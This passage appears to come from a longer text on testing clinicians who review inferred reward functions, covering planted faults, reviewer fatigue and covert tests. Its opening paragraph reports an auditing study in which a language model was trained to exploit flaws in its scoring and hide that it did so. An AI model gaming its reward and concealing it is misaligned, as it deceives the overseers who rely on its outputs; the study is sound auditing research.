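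In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used to train such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. A clinician who receives only a table of weights is in a position more like the fourth team's, and might do better with access to the patient records.

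A test with simulated demonstrators can expose a bad method or a biased reviewer, but a good result may not carry over to a hospital. A simulated doctor makes exactly the kind of mistakes the IRL method assumes, sees only what is in the database, and never gets tired.

### Time, realism and alertness

These tests take a lot of expert time. At the Münster team's pace of three minutes per curve, a reviewer would need two hours to judge 40 faulty and sound curves, and a panel of six would need twelve hours in total. Court and colleagues stopped at 20 patients because they did not expect the physicists to have time for more. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), a paper on judging whether game characters move like people, calls human tests extremely costly because every new version of a program needs new judgements. Each new version of a reward also needs new judgements, so it makes sense to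 save line-ups for a version the developers intend to use.

Long sessions also make reviewers worse. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) planted faulty treatment plans in the weekly meetings where radiation oncologists check one another's work. The doctors caught 55% of the clinically significant faults. According to *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, an editorial on the study by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), they caught 75% in the first half-hour of a meeting and 25% in the last. The doctors spent an average of 75 seconds on each case.

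Planted errors may differ from real ones. If a developer reverses the sign on lactate, any clinician can see the error, so the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers find real errors. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks*, which tests software instead of people, took its planted errors from a professional body's list of high-risk failures and put them in 5% of the plans. No such list exists for inferred rewards, but developers can start from the errors that reviewers have found in clinical models. Planting an error in the data and refitting the model is better than editing a weight. For example, a time window that starts at the wrong moment may shift several weights slightly, and reviewers have to recognise that pattern in practice.

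Reviewers tend to catch more faults when they know faults exist. Chera and colleagues report that the doctors' catch rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of them learned about the experiment. In Court and colleagues' study, a physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after somebody mentioned the problem. A catch rate from reviewers who expect planted faults therefore probably overstates how many they would catch in an ordinary review.

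Covert tests avoid this problem but create others. Talcott's team put most of the faults into palliative cases to avoid any risk of treating a patient with a faulty plan. Chera and colleagues suspect that doctors check such cases less carefully. Reviewers may also resent the deception. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that some rewards may contain planted faults, without saying how many or what kind, and to remove every altered reward before anyone can use it.

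If alertness improves reviews, developers may want to keep reviewers alert. Talcott and colleagues suggest routinely inserting faulty plans into meetings. *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), a report from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommends a similar exercise for training. It explains that a physicist may check several plans before encountering a serious problem, and that simulated errors provide practice in the meantime. Developers who insert faulty rewards into reviews should keep counting false alarms as well as the errors reviewers catch.
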